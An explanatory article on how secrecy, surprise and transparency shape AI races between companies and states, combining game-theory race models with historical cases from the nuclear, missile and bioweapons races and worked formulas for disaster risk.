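# Secrecy, surprise and transparency in competition between AI developers and states

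## What competitors can hide, and from whom

Companies race to build and sell the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and states, above all the United States and China, compete for the economic and military advantages those models may bring. Each competitor has to decide how fast to go and how much time and money to divert to testing, security and safety research. It bases these decisions largely on what it believes about the others, often with little evidence. For example, a company can try out the products its rivals sell, but not the models they keep for their own staff.

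In economics, an information asymmetry exists when one party knows something relevant that another does not. The parties can be two competitors, or a developer and its regulator. Secrecy means deliberately maintaining such an asymmetry. Transparency means making information available to a specific audience, so a developer can be transparent with a regulator and secretive towards everyone else. Surprise occurs when a competitor or regulator learns that a capability is much more advanced, or much less advanced, than it had believed.

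### Five things a competitor may not know

A developer may not know its own chance of success. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, separate this from ordinary luck in research. A laboratory can know its own strength and still lose to a weaker team that finds the answer by luck. The deeper uncertainty is whether its people and money contribute to progress at all. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) studies a commercial version, in which firms are unsure of their success rate and may disclose or hide a success at an intermediate stage. A rival's announcement then also gives a firm information about its own prospects, because it shows that the intermediate stage can be passed.

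Developers' ignorance of a rival's progress, the usual concern in discussions of secrecy, comes partly from timing alone. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that reach a capability some time before outsiders can observe it, a delay called the deployment lag. During the lag, the developer has an internal model, which it may use but has not released. The longer the lag, the bigger the lead a firm can build before anyone responds.

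Competitors can also hide their intentions. A state may know exactly how strong its rival is but have no idea whether the rival would cut safety work to win, or what it would do with a victory. These two doubts reinforce each other. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) describes the old security dilemma, in which a country arms to protect itself and its neighbour, unable to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, arms too.

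The technology's dangers may be unknown to everyone, in which case nobody can disclose them. *Safety Not Guaranteed* asks when states will deploy a technology before they have learned how to minimise its risks. Once a laboratory's tests find something alarming, though, the laboratory has private knowledge of the danger, which Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, distinguishes from the laboratory's progress. Dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects but can turn up in early ones. Publishing them may not settle how safe the technology is, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) expects even actors who try to behave responsibly to disagree about what is safe.

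Finally, a competitor may not know whether its rival has stopped, because a laboratory that has halted work can look much the same from outside as one that is quietly preparing its next model. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) calls the gap between a firm's stopping and its rival's finding out a detection lag, and distinguishes it from trust, the belief that the rival is the sort of firm that would ever stop. Better monitoring shortens the lag, but it helps less when a firm is convinced that its rival will never stop.

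### Speed against safety

Most formal work on these races assumes a safety–performance trade-off, in which effort spent on safety slows a competitor down. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) describes safety as "a tax on capability" because checks and staged deployment reduce risk but delay progress. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists the costs to a company, which include data curation, system testing and forgoing lucrative products.

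How much the tax hurts depends on the value of being first, which is easy to overstate. Askell and colleagues concede that latecomers can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to deploy prematurely, but that firms sometimes hold back to learn from their rivals' experiments.

An invented example shows how the trade-off affects two developers, A and B, who each work either carefully or fast. Winning safely is worth 100, coming second to a safe winner is worth 20, and a disaster leaves both with 0. If both work at the same speed, each has an even chance of winning. Otherwise the fast one wins. Only a fast winner can cause a disaster, and it does so half the time.

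| Illustrative payoffs (A's first, then B's) | B goes carefully | B goes fast |
|---|---|---|
| A goes carefully | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| A goes fast | 50, 10 | 30, 30 |

If A and B both go carefully, each has an even chance of getting 100 or 20, which averages 60. If only A goes fast, it is certain to win, but half the time its win ends in a disaster that leaves both with nothing, so A expects 50 and B expects 10. If both go fast, the same risk of disaster cuts each side's expected payoff from 60 to 30.

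An equilibrium (in full, a Nash equilibrium) is a set of strategies in which no competitor can do better by changing only its own strategy (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, *Robert Aumann's and Thomas Schelling's Contributions to Game Theory*, 2005). The example has two equilibria. If both competitors are careful, neither gains by speeding up (it would get 50 instead of 60), and if both are fast, neither gains by slowing down (it would get 10 instead of 30). Game theorists call this structure a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit alone.

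Which equilibrium the developers reach depends on what each believes the other will do. Suppose A puts the chance that B will be careful at 80%. Going carefully is then worth 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 10 = 50 to A, and going fast is worth 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 30 = 46, so A goes carefully. If A's estimate drops to 50%, going carefully is worth 35 and going fast is worth 40, so A goes fast. A switches when its estimate falls below two-thirds, even if B has not changed. The Academy's paper has a similar table for war and peace, in which two generals who both prefer peace may fight purely because they distrust each other. Thomas Schelling, the economist whose work the paper describes, thought a little nervousness about the other side's intentions could spread until peace broke down.

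A's choice also depends on what it thinks losing would mean. If A valued second place at 60 instead of 20, because it expected B to share the benefits, it would be careful if it thought the chance of B being careful was above one in four.

Beliefs about danger can change which game the developers are playing. Suppose both come to think that a fast winner causes a disaster only 20% of the time. Going fast against a careful rival now yields 80, two fast developers get 48 each, and a careful developer facing a fast one gets 16. Going fast is better whatever the rival does, so both end up with 48 when they could have had 60 by both being careful. In this prisoner's dilemma, A's estimate of B's carefulness no longer affects A's choice. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the same point about a choice between building superintelligence (AI far beyond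 human ability) and pausing. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster passes 10%. Assurance about the rival then matters a great deal, whereas below 10%, learning that the rival has paused gives no reason to pause too.

The slide towards the worse outcome is called a race to the bottom, and it also appears in the first formal model of an AI race, from 2013. In Askell and colleagues' account, one company cuts its safety work to gain speed, its rivals see their expected places in the race fall, and they cut too. The companies end up in roughly the same relative positions as before, but with riskier systems. This can happen without secrecy. In Abraham and colleagues' model, two countries have the same information and can still get stuck where neither gains by changing alone, although both would gain by changing together.

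It is less clear how far companies would cut safety in a race to the bottom. Askell and colleagues think they could cut it until winning is barely worthwhile. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) goes further, with a model in which firms in a market above a critical size race even though reaching artificial general intelligence has negative expected value.

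Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they have not abandoned their safety standards to get there first. Askell and colleagues attribute this to regulation, liability and customers, which make unsafe products expensive for their makers. But all three depend on information about how safe a product is. A buyer who cannot tell a risky system from a safe one will not pay more for the safe one, a regulator who cannot tell may be too strict or too lax, and a company can be overconfident about its own product.

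### Reading a rival's moves

In the example, both developers knew the payoffs. In a game with private information, or incomplete information, some player knows something relevant that the others do not. Mäler, in his *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, gave the example of a government that wants to deregulate a firm without knowing the firm's costs, which the managers know. John Harsanyi, who shared that year's prize, showed how to analyze such games. Roughly, his method treats the other player as one of several possible types and assigns a probability to each. An equilibrium then has to specify what each type would do and what everybody else would conclude from seeing it.

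In the earlier example, A is 80% sure that B is a patient developer, who will go carefully, and 20% sure that B is an impatient one, who will go fast. B then unexpectedly brings forward a release. A thinks a patient developer would do this one time in five and an impatient one nine times in ten. Out of 100 rivals like B, 80 would be patient, and 16 of those would release early. The other 20 would be impatient, and 18 of those would release early. So 16 of the 34 early releasers would be patient, and A's confidence that B is patient drops from 80% to about 47%. That is below two-thirds, so A speeds up. A has reasoned correctly, but there is still nearly an even chance that B is patient.

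B can work this out too, and will choose its moves partly based on what they would reveal. Robert Aumann and two colleagues studied this problem in the 1960s in research on arms control negotiations. The Royal Swedish Academy describes the choice: a player with private information can exploit it now and risk revealing it, or hold back and gain more later. A laboratory deciding whether to ship a product built on a secret method faces that choice. Revealing information can also start a cycle of distrust, because B will notice A speeding up and trust A less in turn. Askell and colleagues point out that trust builds in the same way, because each side's visible confidence gives the other a reason to be more confident.

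### One disclosure, four audiences

If a developer announces that its internal model can find serious flaws in widely used software, people have warning and can patch their systems or debate whether anyone should build such models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists the loss of this public debate among the harms of racing, because racing promotes secrecy.

A regulator can use the same news to decide what to inspect and what to require. It may also need technical detail that would be reckless to publish, which is a reason to share that detail in confidence. But information shared in confidence can leak. According to a 2021 review in Ethics & International Affairs of Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson's book *Secrets in Global Governance*, some states and firms withhold information from international bodies even when sharing it would clear them or incriminate a rival,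 because they fear the rival will learn of it and adapt.

The rival learns from the announcement that the technology is more dangerous than it may have thought, which is a reason to slow down, and that the developer is probably further ahead, which is a reason to hurry. Ding bases his analysis on these two opposing incentives. Their net effect depends on how much the rival stands to gain by catching up, so there is no general rule for whether a safety warning slows a race or speeds it up.

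Allies mostly want to know what they can rely on. An essay in War on the Rocks reports the view that open dissent in the United States reassures foreign allies that its underlying policy is stable. It also reports the broader argument that a lack of information leads to mistrust and arms races. A developer's public announcement can reassure an ally but alarm a rival, and the developer cannot keep it from reaching both.

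### When true information does harm

In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He catalogues such hazards but leaves open how common they are and how they weigh against the benefits of knowledge, so his list is not by itself an argument for secrecy.

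Some information is obviously worth hiding, such as the blueprint of a weapon. Other information can be worth hiding even if it contains no technical detail. In what Bostrom calls an idea hazard, a general idea is enough for a capable developer to work out the rest. Sometimes the "mere demonstration" that a thing is possible makes it more likely that someone else will succeed in building it. A laboratory that was spreading its effort over ten approaches, unsure whether any would work, now knows that at least one does. An announcement can therefore help a rival even if it withholds every method.

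Secrecy also has risks. An adversary who notices a clumsy attempt at concealment may infer that the idea is valuable and put more money into it. Secrets may also get harder to keep as a lead grows. Bostrom considers a country that can hide only about one generation of weapons beyond its enemy's level. If it introduces new generations faster, its lead stays the same size, and both countries reach more destructive weapons sooner.

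## Secrecy and mistaken beliefs in the nuclear and missile races, 1939–1991

Writers on AI races often base arguments on six episodes from the Second World War and the Cold War, in which governments built dangerous weapons while guessing at what their rivals had. They usually describe each episode in a paragraph or less, and get several details wrong, according to historians and archival records.

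### The race against a German bomb

At first, nuclear physicists published almost everything. The German chemist Otto Hahn discovered fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus, in December 1938 and announced it within weeks. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilárd had thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 but kept the idea secret because he saw that it could be used to make a bomb. *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015), a summary of research that the AI-safety institute MIRI commissioned to look for lessons about AI, credits him with foreseeing the weapon's power and its role in a war with Germany.

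In 1939 Szilárd asked other physicists to keep quiet too. Enrico Fermi, in New York, agreed after some argument. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused, and in April published measurements showing that a chain reaction was possible. A week later German officials held a secret meeting on fission and started a secret project, according to Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*.

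American scientists began to conceal more in 1940. Szilárd got Fermi to withhold his finding that graphite works well in a reactor, and another physicist to withhold a paper on what turned out to be the route to a plutonium bomb. The Germans had measured graphite wrongly, so they relied on heavy water from a Norwegian plant that the Allies kept sabotaging. Szilárd's secrecy may not be why their mistake went uncorrected, since Soviet physicists published the correct result for graphite in an American journal in 1940 and the Germans don't seem to have noticed. More generally, Wellerstein (2013) warns in *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project?* that the lack of a German bomb is weak evidence that the secrecy worked, since the Germans may have heard of the American project and not believed it. Soviet scientists inferred from the secrecy itself that the Americans were building a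 bomb, because the names of leading physicists had vanished from the journals.

American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942, according to Wellerstein's *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (2015). That June, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory, warned that German bombs could be falling in 1943. He had no intelligence about the German work, but assumed that the Germans knew what the Americans knew and might have started earlier. At about the same time, German officials decided that a bomb would take too much effort to matter in the war, and left their scientists with a modest reactor project. The American programme got top priority that September and spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years as in the previous three.

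The Allies were slow to learn the truth about the German bomb project. By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy in German scientific publishing, had concluded that the project was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, replied in January 1944 that he could not rely on this while any doubt remained. His difficulty was real, because a lack of evidence for a bomb project did not prove that there was none. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, whose team followed the advancing troops into German laboratories, reported that Germany had no bomb and would not get one soon, but Groves was not convinced until the spring of 1945.

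Learning that there was no race changed very little. Ord calculates that 51% of the programme's spending came in 1944, after the British had reached their conclusion. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Los Alamos laboratory once this was clear. Japan had meanwhile become another target for the project.

Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to act, later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail to build a bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues say he wrote this to Roosevelt, but Roosevelt died in April 1945, and Ord traces the remark to *Newsweek* in March 1947. Ord also thinks Einstein's original fear was reasonable. Germany had committed itself earlier than the United States, and it spent more on its V-2 rocket than the Americans spent on the bomb. On that view, the mistake lay more in doing so little to check whether Germany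 was still racing than in starting the race. Ord finds it puzzling that the Allies hardly spied on the German programme until late in the war.

The bomb project is also a standard example of putting speed ahead of safety. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the project, noticed that a nuclear explosion might in theory ignite the atmosphere. Emery-Xu and colleagues write that he urged delay and stayed worried until after the first test, in July 1945. In Ord's account, the physicists did the calculations at once, and these convinced Teller and the others that it could not happen. Ord is troubled that wartime secrecy kept outsiders from checking the calculations, and that the people who made them wanted the bomb to go ahead. The same scientific establishment did get a calculation badly wrong in 1954, when the hydrogen bomb in the Castle Bravo test exploded with three times the predicted force.

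### What Soviet spies saved

American and British leaders mistakenly believed they had kept the bomb secret from the Soviet Union, their wartime ally. Soviet intelligence had a summary of Britain's atomic research by September 1941 and eventually obtained about 10,000 pages of technical material. Two spies separately supplied the design of the plutonium bomb, in which explosives compress a metal core until it detonates.

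This mistaken belief affected policy. In 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr proposed telling the Soviets about the bomb before using it, hoping to avoid an arms race. Roosevelt was sympathetic, but Winston Churchill rejected any concession. Ord points out that there was little to lose, because the Soviets already had the secrets, though this doesn't show that the plan would have worked.

The spying came to light in stages. The exposure of the British physicist Alan Nunn May in 1946 may have hurt the chances of international control of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and Klaus Fuchs, its most important source, confessed the following winter. Theodore Hall had handed over the same design at nineteen, but his role became public only in 1995.

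Historians disagree about how much time all this saved. Ord gives the usual estimate as one to two years. David Holloway, who wrote *Stalin and the Bomb*, thought that intelligence saved the Soviets two or three. Michael Gordin doubts that it saved any, because Soviet scientists, who had reason to fear execution if the test failed, laboriously checked whatever the spies sent. He concedes that the intelligence spared them a lot of uncertainty. Even that may have mattered, because Stalin refused to back a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly, some historians think, because he now had a bomb to deter the Americans.

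The most valuable secret was that a bomb could be built, and the United States revealed it by bombing Hiroshima. The Soviets immediately scaled up their programme. Bostrom warned that the "mere demonstration" that something is possible can have this effect. Days after the bombing, the United States published the Smyth Report, an official technical history, partly to make clear what scientists could and could not discuss. The first edition mentioned by mistake that a reactor's by-products can "poison" it, and the second edition omitted the sentence. Soviet readers compared the two editions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

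The Soviet espionage suggests that an AI developer's rivals could easily steal a general idea or a design, but would find it much harder to steal an experienced researcher's sense of which problems to work on. If progress comes mostly from building larger systems, stolen ideas help less, though a thief who copies a trained model gets the result without needing the ideas. Ord guesses that even a laboratory as well guarded as Los Alamos would lose its key ideas within two months to two years. He concludes that a developer that puts off safety work until it has a lead may have no lead to use for it. The main objection, which he accepts has some force, is that Soviet recruiters could appeal to a worldwide communist movement, and an AI company's rivals have nothing quite like it. Money, patriotism or a belief in open software might still motivate people to pass on secrets.

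### Sputnik

On 4 October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Americans had expected to be first. A rocket that could reach orbit could presumably also carry a warhead to the United States. The US State Department's *Sputnik, 1957* describes the launch as a shock to experts as well as citizens, and Emery-Xu and colleagues write that it surprised policymakers.

The president, at least, had been warned that the Soviets could soon launch a satellite. Ryan and Keeley (2017), in *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, cite an intelligence estimate from December 1955 that the Soviets could orbit a simple satellite by 1958, and another from March 1957 that they could do it that year. They were writing in the CIA's own journal, and the agency had been accused of failure over Sputnik, so they were not neutral. But both estimates predate the launch, and they show that analysts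 knew what the Soviets could do, though not the exact date.

President Eisenhower had decided not to race the Soviets to launch a satellite. In 1955 his administration chose a new navy rocket, Vanguard, over an army proposal that promised a satellite a year sooner, because it wanted to keep the scientific project separate from military missiles. Eisenhower also knew from U-2 spy planes that the Soviets were not far ahead in long-range missiles. He did not reveal this evidence at his press conference on 9 October 1957, and neither the press nor the public believed his reassurances. In November the CIA's director advised him to disclose that the United States could photograph Soviet missile sites, but he declined.

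Public alarm therefore drove much of what followed. Congress opened hearings in November, according to NASA's history. The first attempt to launch an American satellite failed on live television on 6 December, and a different rocket, the Jupiter-C, put one into orbit on 31 January 1958, according to Constituting America's *USSR Launches Sputnik, Shocks the United States Into the Space Age*. By September Eisenhower had signed laws creating NASA and funding more science teaching. This is good evidence that a public surprise can speed up a competitor within months. It is much weaker evidence that surprise leads competitors to cut corners on safety, because creating a space agency and funding science teaching are not examples of that.

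The administration even saw an advantage in coming second. American Spacecraft's *One Small Ball in the Air* quotes Donald Quarles, a senior defence official, telling Eisenhower that the Russians had "done us a good turn". Sputnik had flown over other countries without protest, so American spy satellites could do the same.

### The missile gap

The Soviets had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) about six weeks before Sputnik, and their leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as an attempt to make the Americans believe they were hopelessly behind and give way. The Americans instead set out to catch up. US Air Force analysts expected the Soviets to have hundreds of ICBMs, possibly as early as 1959.

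American agencies never agreed on the number of Soviet long-range missiles. The 1960 figures below come from a CIA memorandum, *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). The September 1961 figures come from the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces*, the published text of the estimate that ended the scare.

| Who estimated, and when | Soviet ICBMs in 1961 | Soviet ICBMs in mid-1963 |
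|---|---|---|
| Air Force, 1960 | 200 | 700 |
| CIA, 1960 | 150 | 400 |
| Army and Navy, 1960 | 50 | 200 |
| Agencies jointly, September 1961 | 10–25 | 75–125 |
| Air Force dissent, September 1961 | about 50 | about 250 |

The Air Force, which flew the bombers and would operate the new missiles, gave the highest figure both times. Censors have blacked out the sources of the new evidence in the September text, but the analysts were counting launch pads at individual sites across the western Soviet Union, which suggests they had overhead photographs. Gresham writes in a popular history of the episode that the revision also drew on information from Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet officer spying for the West.

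AI papers usually report that the United States discovered in 1961 that it had 40 missiles to the Soviets' four. The figure of four comes from *The Doomsday Machine*, by Daniel Ellsberg, a former analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force. The September 1961 estimate gives no such figure. It allowed for as few as "a few launchers", but also for undiscovered sites. Some retellings also put the discovery in June 1961, when the official estimate was still 50 to 100. The belief that the Soviets were ahead was still wrong, because the Americans led on all of the September figures except the Air Force's.

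Ellsberg had joined RAND convinced that he was helping to prevent a Soviet surprise attack. The finding undercut that belief. If the Soviets could have built hundreds of missiles in three years and had chosen not to, they had probably not been planning an attack. Writers on AI compare him to Szilárd. Both men were clever and well-meaning, and both joined a crash programme out of fear of a totalitarian rival that turned out not to be racing. These writers conclude that people should make sure a race exists before joining it, and be wary when secrecy makes that hard to check.

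That is sound advice, but the archive doesn't fully support the story that the Soviets weren't racing. The United States had misjudged the timing and type of their missiles more than their ambition. The September analysts believed that the Soviets had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their first, cumbersome ICBMs and to develop a better one. They thought Soviet leaders still wanted several hundred ICBMs as soon as practicable. They also counted 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of America's European allies.

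In a speech in October 1961, Roswell Gilpatric, a senior Pentagon official, signalled to the Soviets that Washington knew they were bluffing about their missile strength. The American build-up continued, and passed 1,000 ICBMs by 1965. Like the atomic bomb programme, it had begun in fear of a rival and went on after the evidence no longer supported that fear. By then it had its own budgets, factories and supporters.

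Secrecy on both sides had prolonged the error. Khrushchev could bluff because outsiders could not inspect his missile sites, and Eisenhower could not rebut his critics without revealing how much he had seen.

### Two hidden programmes

South Africa is the usual example of secrecy preventing a race. It assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979, had built five more by 1990, and then dismantled them all. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme in 1993, when rivals no longer had an arsenal to match. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that South Africa's rivals stayed out of a race because they did not know how far behind they were. They call the first weapon thermonuclear, but it was a simpler fission bomb.

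That may be so, but few of those rivals could have built a bomb anyway, and the two superpowers already had thousands. The secret was also imperfect. The United States grew suspicious when South Africa refused inspections, and cut off its supplies of nuclear fuel. Secrecy probably did spare South Africa heavier pressure to stop, which helped it but left everyone else worse off.

President Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States was giving up biological weapons, and it destroyed its stocks. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such weapons in 1972, but it had no inspections. Soviet officials wrongly assumed that the Americans would cheat, and they also thought the Americans were ahead in genetics. They went on to build the largest biological weapons programme in history, partly in closed cities that most maps left out.

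In April 1979 (not 1982, as Emery-Xu and colleagues state), anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted the military's responsibility in 1992. Secrecy had hidden the programme from both the Soviet Union's treaty partners and its own citizens, who were most exposed to the programme's accidents.

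The usual explanation, that the Soviets cheated because they misjudged the Americans, may be too generous. The programme employed many people who stood to gain from its growth, and an American threat was a convenient reason to keep paying them. Even so, Nixon's announcement suggests that openness alone may not calm a rival, since the Soviets had no way to check it and evidently did not believe it.

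### Reasoning from six cases

Secrecy contributed to the nuclear race against Germany and to the missile race, and it may have helped prevent a race over South Africa. How far these cases apply to AI depends partly on who chose them, because writers who want to warn against a sprint tend to choose races that turned out to be mistaken. Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate a model that sorts races by the capability gap and by what each side knows, using one historical example for each of the four combinations. A single example can show that an outcome is possible, but not that the gap or the secrecy caused it.

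Governments have also underestimated their rivals. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, sooner than Americans expected. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development* finds that American analysts in the 1960s did not foresee the sacrifices Soviet leaders would make to match or overtake the American missile force. An official who had learned from the missile gap to discount alarming forecasts would have been wrong within a few years.

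The weapons of the Cold War were also unusually easy to see. The American bomb project employed 125,000 people at its peak. Nuclear tests spread fallout, and a launch site took well over a year to build. The analysts of September 1961 were confident they would notice if the Soviets began a large programme of new launch sites. An AI developer needs large data centres, which are visible too, but it can train a much more dangerous model in a building that looks the same from above as it did the year before.

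## Does knowing a rival's strength make a race safer? Models from 2013 to 2023

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built the first formal model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). They were surprised to find that teams are more likely to cause a disaster if they know more about each other's strength, or even about their own. Ten years later, Emery-Xu and colleagues added luck to the model and found that in many races teams are safer when they know each other's strength than when they have to guess it. The two papers agree more than their abstracts suggest, and a little algebra shows where they differ.

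### A race that the highest score always wins

Suppose n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability x, which stands for its talent, money and ideas, is random and equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, x − s, builds its AI first. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Only the winner's safety level matters, because the other teams never switch on an AI.

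A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) write in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* that a team with e = 0.4 regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster. At e = 1, the team regards the two as equally bad.

The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. If μ is 4, the strongest possible team is 4 ahead of the weakest, and a weaker team can seldom catch up by cutting corners. If μ is close to 0, the teams are almost equally skilled and whoever takes the most risk wins.

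In equilibrium, a team's expected loss from reducing its safety by a tiny amount ε equals its expected gain. If the team was going to win anyway, the reduction makes a disaster more likely by ε. But it may also let the team overtake a rival that would have beaten it, which is worth e × s because the team then gets s instead of (1 − e)s.

In the first case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the truth in 2013, when research groups knew what resources they had but not how hard AI was or which route led to it. The teams are all in the same position, so they choose the same safety level s and each wins with probability 1/n. If a team cuts its safety by ε, the added risk therefore lowers its expected payoff by ε/n. The cut changes who wins only if the team was trailing its best rival by less than ε, which has a probability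 of about ε/μ, so the expected gain is ε × es/μ. The loss and the gain balance when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams still end up with higher scores, since otherwise a team could gain by discarding some of its capability. A team with capability x therefore wins if all the others are weaker, which has probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹. A weak team has little to lose by cutting corners, because it bears the extra danger only if it wins, and it rarely does. In equilibrium, each team chooses s = x/K, capped again at 1, where K = 1 + (n − 1)e. For two teams, K = 1 + e.

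If every team knows every capability, only the capability gap between the top two teams, Δ, matters. If the leader chooses a safety level of s, the second team can catch up by choosing s − Δ. It would then get s − Δ by winning, compared with (1 − e)s by losing, where e is the level of enmity. Catching up isn't worth it as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e. For example, with an enmity of 0.5 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6. The second team could catch up by dropping to 0.3, but it also gets 0.3 by letting the leader win.

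Averaging the winner's risk, 1 − s, over all the capabilities that chance might hand out gives the probability of disaster.

| What teams know | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en), or 0 if μ ≥ en |
| Their own capability | x/K | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)K) if μ < K; otherwise Kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e | 1 − μ/((n + 1)e) if μ < e; otherwise that plus (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/((n + 1)eμⁿ) |

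### Two worked cases

With two teams, these formulas can rank private and public knowledge either way.

| Two teams | Know nothing | Know only themselves | Know everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 1, μ = 4 | 0% | 8.3% | 22.9% |
| e = 0.5, μ = 1 | 0% | 55.6% | 41.7% |

When e = 1 and μ = 4, the rivals hate to lose but skill matters a lot. Under private knowledge, a team cuts corners only if its capability is below K = 2, the middle of the range. Such a team can win only if its rival is also below 2. This happens in one race in four, and the danger in those races averages one in three, so the overall danger is 8.3%. Under public knowledge, the leader cuts corners whenever its lead is less than 1. This happens in 44% of races, and the danger in those races averages 52%, so the overall danger is about 23%. Openness is worse here because two strong teams, which would each have felt safe without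 knowing the other's capability, learn that they are closely matched and cut corners.

At e = 0.5 and μ = 1, skill matters much less. K is now 1.5, which is more than any team's capability, so under private knowledge every team takes some risk. Even the most capable team possible chooses a safety of only two-thirds, because its rival might be just behind it. Under public knowledge, the leader is ahead by at least 0.5 in a quarter of races, and knowing this, it takes no risk. In the other three-quarters the danger averages 55.6%, the same as under private knowledge. The whole benefit of openness in this example therefore comes from races in which the leader learns that it is far enough ahead to take no risk.

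Armstrong and colleagues explain the pattern by how fast each danger fades as μ, the importance of skill, increases. Public knowledge is dangerous when the top two teams are close in skill, and the chance of that shrinks roughly as 1/μ. Private knowledge is dangerous when the winner is weak, which happens only if all n teams are weak, and the chance of that shrinks like 1/μⁿ. Private knowledge is therefore always safer once μ is large enough.

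For two teams, setting the formulas equal shows that, when μ is at least 1 + e, public knowledge is riskier than private if μ is greater than ((1 + e)² + e²)/(3e). At an enmity of 0.5, this threshold is μ = 5/3. Emery-Xu and colleagues print the condition with a cube in place of the first square, which must be a slip. At e = 0.5 and μ = 2, their version would make public knowledge safer, but the formulas give a risk of 22.9% for public and 18.8% for private. When enmity is at its maximum of 1, public knowledge is never safer than private, whatever μ is.

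The claim in the 2013 paper's abstract that danger rises the more teams know is therefore too strong. Complete ignorance is always safest in this model, but a team that already knows its own strength may be less dangerous if it also learns its rival's, provided enmity is below the maximum and skill doesn't matter too much.

### Fewer enemies and fewer teams

Lower enmity makes the race safer under all three kinds of knowledge. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. They add in a footnote that secrecy can hinder trust, so a policy of keeping each team's knowledge secret might raise enmity while removing the information hazard.

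Bova and colleagues work out what happens if teams agree in advance to share the prize. Under a windfall clause, firms promise to donate a share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. The winner keeps less, so losing matters less, and firms behave as if their enmity were lower. Suppose firms pledge half the prize and consider a donation 20% as bad as a disaster. This multiplies their effective enmity by (1 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5 × 0.2), or about 0.56, lowering an enmity of 0.9 to 0.5. With two teams and μ = 1.44, the probability of disaster starts at 49% under both public and private knowledge. The pledge lowers it to 31% under public knowledge but only to 36% under private knowledge, so sharing the prize makes openness look better as well as making the race safer.

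A promise like this is useful only if firms keep it. Bova and colleagues find that firms would seldom want to back out after learning each other's strength, even though the leader might be expected to lose interest at that point. It is harder to know whether a firm would keep its promise after winning, since it might by then be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

More teams usually mean more danger. At e = 1 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five raises the probability of disaster from 0 to 20% if teams know no one's skill, from 8.3% to 33.3% if they know only their own, and from 22.9% to 45.2% if they know everyone's. But when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, five teams can be safer than two (1.3% against 3% at e = 0.5 and μ = 5), because the winner of a large field is rarely weak. Armstrong and colleagues don't recommend splitting up laboratories on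 this basis, since the resulting teams would have to forget what they knew about each other.

### Adding luck

In the 2013 model, a team whose score is a billionth higher than its rival's wins for certain. An early draft of the 2023 paper, *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), calls this assumption extreme because research involves luck. The assumption strongly affects the results under public knowledge, where both teams can see the tiny lead and know that it will decide the race.

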